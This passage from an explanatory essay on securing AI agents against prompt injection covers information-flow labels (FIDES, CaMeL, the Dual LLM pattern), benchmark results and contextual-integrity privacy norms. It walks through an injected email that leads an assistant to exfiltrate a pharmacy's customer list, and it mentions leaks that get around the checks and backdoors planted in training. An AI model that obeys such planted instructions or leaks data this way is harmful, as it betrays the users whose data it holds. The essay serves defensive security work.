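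Willison considers blocking even 99 per cent of attacks a failing grade for a security mechanism. This is reasonable when attacks cost almost nothing, because an attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 pharmacies still succeeds at about a hundred of them. Training is worth having because it prevents many incidents, but a pharmacy cannot rely on it to guarantee a protection goal against a stated attacker.

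### Two old rules for labels

CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) and FIDES (Microsoft, 2025) surround the model with a conventional program that labels data by source and sensitivity and checks each action before it happens. Neither system therefore relies on the model to recognise an attack. The rules for such labels come from military computing in the 1970s.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formulated the rules for confidentiality. Users may not read anything above their clearance ("no read up"), and a program that has read a secret may not write to a less secret place ("no write down"). Without the ban on writing down, a malicious program run by a general could copy the general's secret files into a folder that everyone can read.

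Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in 1977 to protect integrity. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. A strict ban on reading would make an email assistant useless, so a milder version lets the program read untrustworthy data but then lowers the program's trust level. Narisetty and colleagues apply this version to agents, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email may no longer authorise an action that requires trust.

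In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe how FIDES combines labels. If the assistant derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ chooses the more restrictive value. Trusted and untrusted data together give an untrusted result, and public and private data together give a private one. The early system ADEPT used the same principle for secrecy levels.

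### An outside email and a private file

The labels develop as follows when the pharmacist asks for her summary and the model obeys the stranger's sentence:

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of everything read so far |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist asks for a summary of new emails | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The assistant reads the stranger's email | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
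| The assistant opens the customer list | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The assistant requests to send the list to the stranger | Untrusted, private | The program refuses the call |

The assistant may open the list because doing so does not change or send anything. Before the assistant sends the email, the program checks two policies that Costa and colleagues propose. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. The call violates this policy because the stranger's untrusted email led to it. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent only to people entitled to read them, so sending the customer list to the stranger violates it too. The program can block the call or ask the pharmacist, who will hopefully notice that her summary does not require sending the list to a stranger.

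With only the confidentiality policy, the stranger could still make the assistant delete files or send insulting messages. The integrity policy alone would stop an attacker from using injection to send out private data, but it would still let the pharmacist send that data to anyone she likes.

Ordinary access rights would not have prevented the theft, because the assistant needs permission both to open the customer list and to send emails. Every cell of the access matrix is correct, and the danger comes only from combining the two permissions. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, described attacks that were easier because the agent's list of permitted commands already contained everything the attacker needed (Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

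### Keeping outside text away from the planner

With these rules alone, a single outside email would prevent the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the task, including an innocent summary to a colleague. In 2023, Willison proposed the *Dual LLM pattern* to get around this. One model plans the task and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text, only a placeholder such as "email 1". A second, quarantined model reads the email but cannot use tools.

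The planner can now call the quarantined model to summarise email 1 and the mail program to send the result to the colleague. The planner's decision to send something depends only on the pharmacist's request, so the integrity policy allows it. FIDES refines the pattern by hiding only items that would lower the label of what the planner has read.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something about an email's contents, for instance if the pharmacist wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An email with false content can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction, so the pharmacy may decide to let the planner act on the answer.

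CaMeL deals with a remaining weakness of the Dual LLM pattern. In an example that Willison discusses, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. A malicious email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the planner would then send the reminder there without seeing the email. In CaMeL, the planner first turns the request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it and records where each value came from. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter sends the reminder only if the user already trusts that address, and otherwise asks the user first.

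### The tasks that the restrictions block

AgentDojo, a common benchmark, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments, with attacks hidden in the data. In Costa and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent and none against FIDES. When they turned off the policy checks but kept the placeholders, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could read the text behind the placeholders and act on it.

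The policies also blocked many legitimate tasks. The following percentages of tasks were completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of the losses occurred because GPT-4o often confused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Other losses are intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the labels cannot distinguish instructions the user has delegated from those an attacker has planted.

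On the same benchmark, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent, and no attack within its attacker model succeeded, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It needed nearly three times as many tokens.

However, AgentDojo suits systems that make a plan and stick to it, since only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require this. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but a system that took no action would get the same scores. An unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 53 per cent of the tasks without an attack, and 38 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded.

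Two other systems lost less task performance. DRIFT, which can revise its plan while it runs, completed 30 per cent of the tasks with GPT-4o and let through 0.8 per cent of the attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 55 per cent and let through 9 per cent.

The test was somewhat unfair to CaMeL, which relies on user confirmation in doubtful cases, because Li and colleagues told all agents to finish without it. But CaMeL's main problem was that it had to write the whole program before receiving the shop's requests. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES, whose planner can choose its next step based on earlier results.

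Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is, because in practice a careful company makes such an agent ask a person before every consequential action. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could complete without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, a simple agent completed 24.3 per cent, FIDES 50.1 per cent and their own extension of FIDES, Prudentia, 59.1 per cent. Prudentia gives the planner information about the policies and can ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so the user answers one question instead of ten if the email lists ten errands.

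This is a good argument for companies that would otherwise require approval, because people who must approve everything soon stop reading the requests. It is less relevant to companies that would let their agents act unsupervised anyway. Kolluri and colleagues report that Prudentia stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, without ever consulting the user. But the tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which didn't require reading any untrusted text.

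### In use by late 2026

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), lists several limitations. The most worrying is that FIDES treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the tool. If the pharmacy's email tool were unlabelled, the stranger's sentence would pass as trusted. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

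Microsoft and GitHub have also built experimental labels into GitHub's command-line coding assistant and the server that gives agents access to GitHub repositories. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the server labels content from private repositories as trusted. This is convenient but risky, because an employee may copy a stranger's bug report into a private repository, and the server would then label any instruction planted in the report as trusted.

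Few companies seem to use such systems yet. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored 2026 article, states that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, though Microsoft's experimental feature is at least a partial exception. Meanwhile, a Google study cited in the same article found 32 per cent more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability, allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract documents without the user clicking on anything (Collard, in *Beware the poisoned prompt*).

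Researchers have tested the labelling systems mostly on fixed lists of attacks, the kind of test that had made the twelve broken defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent, a related system that restricts an agent's tool calls by rules, with an injection designed to deceive the model that writes those rules. The original attack had succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The new attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time with Progent. This is weak evidence of security, because the test used a small model and a single attack, and disguising the injected instruction may have made it less persuasive.

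CaMeL's developers found ways to leak data around its checks. FIDES has a similar gap. It stops private data from flowing directly to an outsider but does not achieve noninterference. For example, the pharmacist might ask the assistant to order a certain medicine if a patient's test is positive. The order need not contain any private data, but a supplier who knows about the rule learns from its arrival that the test was positive.

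The labels also protect the agent's actions better than its answers. The stranger's email can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, and the pharmacist may act on that summary herself.

### Flows that fit their setting

Private data can also reach the wrong person when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. If each label lists the people who may read an item, a reply based on both emails may go only to those on both lists:

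{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, it could.

A list of permitted readers still leaves out much of what makes a disclosure proper. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a fuller account, *contextual integrity*, in 2004. She describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient and type, the person it is about, and the terms on which it is shared. The flow is proper if all five fit the norms of the setting. For example, a pharmacy may send a customer's billing codes to her insurer to settle a claim. If it sends notes from her consultation instead, the type is wrong. The insurer violates the terms if it uses the codes to raise her premium. A label that only names the insurer as a permitted reader does not rule out either problem.

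Engineers can add some of this to the labels, such as the type of information and the purpose. But someone has to write down the norms for each setting, and these are often unstated and disputed. Kolluri and colleagues ran into this difficulty with Prudentia. It lets users vouch for a whole email, but not release private data in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

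Another option is to leave the judgement to the language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, but older models did poorly in tests. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39 per cent of the time in situations where people would not have done so. PrivacyLens, a benchmark from 2024, tested whether models could answer questions about privacy norms and whether they followed those norms when writing messages as agents. As agents, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39 per cent, although their instructions told them to protect privacy. The models did better at answering the questions than at following the norms, so a model that knows a norm may still break it. Newer models may well have improved.

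An attacker can also invent a situation in which disclosure seems appropriate. In 2024, Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues tried this on an agent based on Google's Gemini Ultra, and the share of user data it protected fell from 94 to 45 per cent. They then had a separate model select the data the task required, and gave the agent only that data before it interacted with the attacker. The agent protected 97 per cent because it no longer had access to the rest.

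A later design by Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai checks an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent and plain-language rules. Google Cloud now uses it in its platform for company agents, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Plain-language rules can express norms that a list of readers cannot, such as "send consultation notes only to the customer's doctor, and only if she has agreed". But checking such a rule requires interpreting its words, so a program cannot do it as mechanically as it compares two labels.

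### The unlabelled part

With labels, an analyst can again map how information flows through an assistant, from each email to what the planner has read and then to each action, and state what information may flow at each step. The labelling program assumes that the model's output may depend on all of its input. This assumption was useless for the hospital's readmission model, because every prediction depends on 100,000 private records, but it works better for the pharmacist's assistant, which reads only a few documents for each task.

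But the labels cover only what the assistant reads while it works. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted and public, which is false if the pharmacy has trained it on old customer emails. The model might then reproduce a customer's diagnosis from its training data in reply to a harmless request, and the program would label the answer "public" and let the assistant send it to anyone. The program would also treat a backdoor introduced during training as trusted, even in a model with a valid signature.
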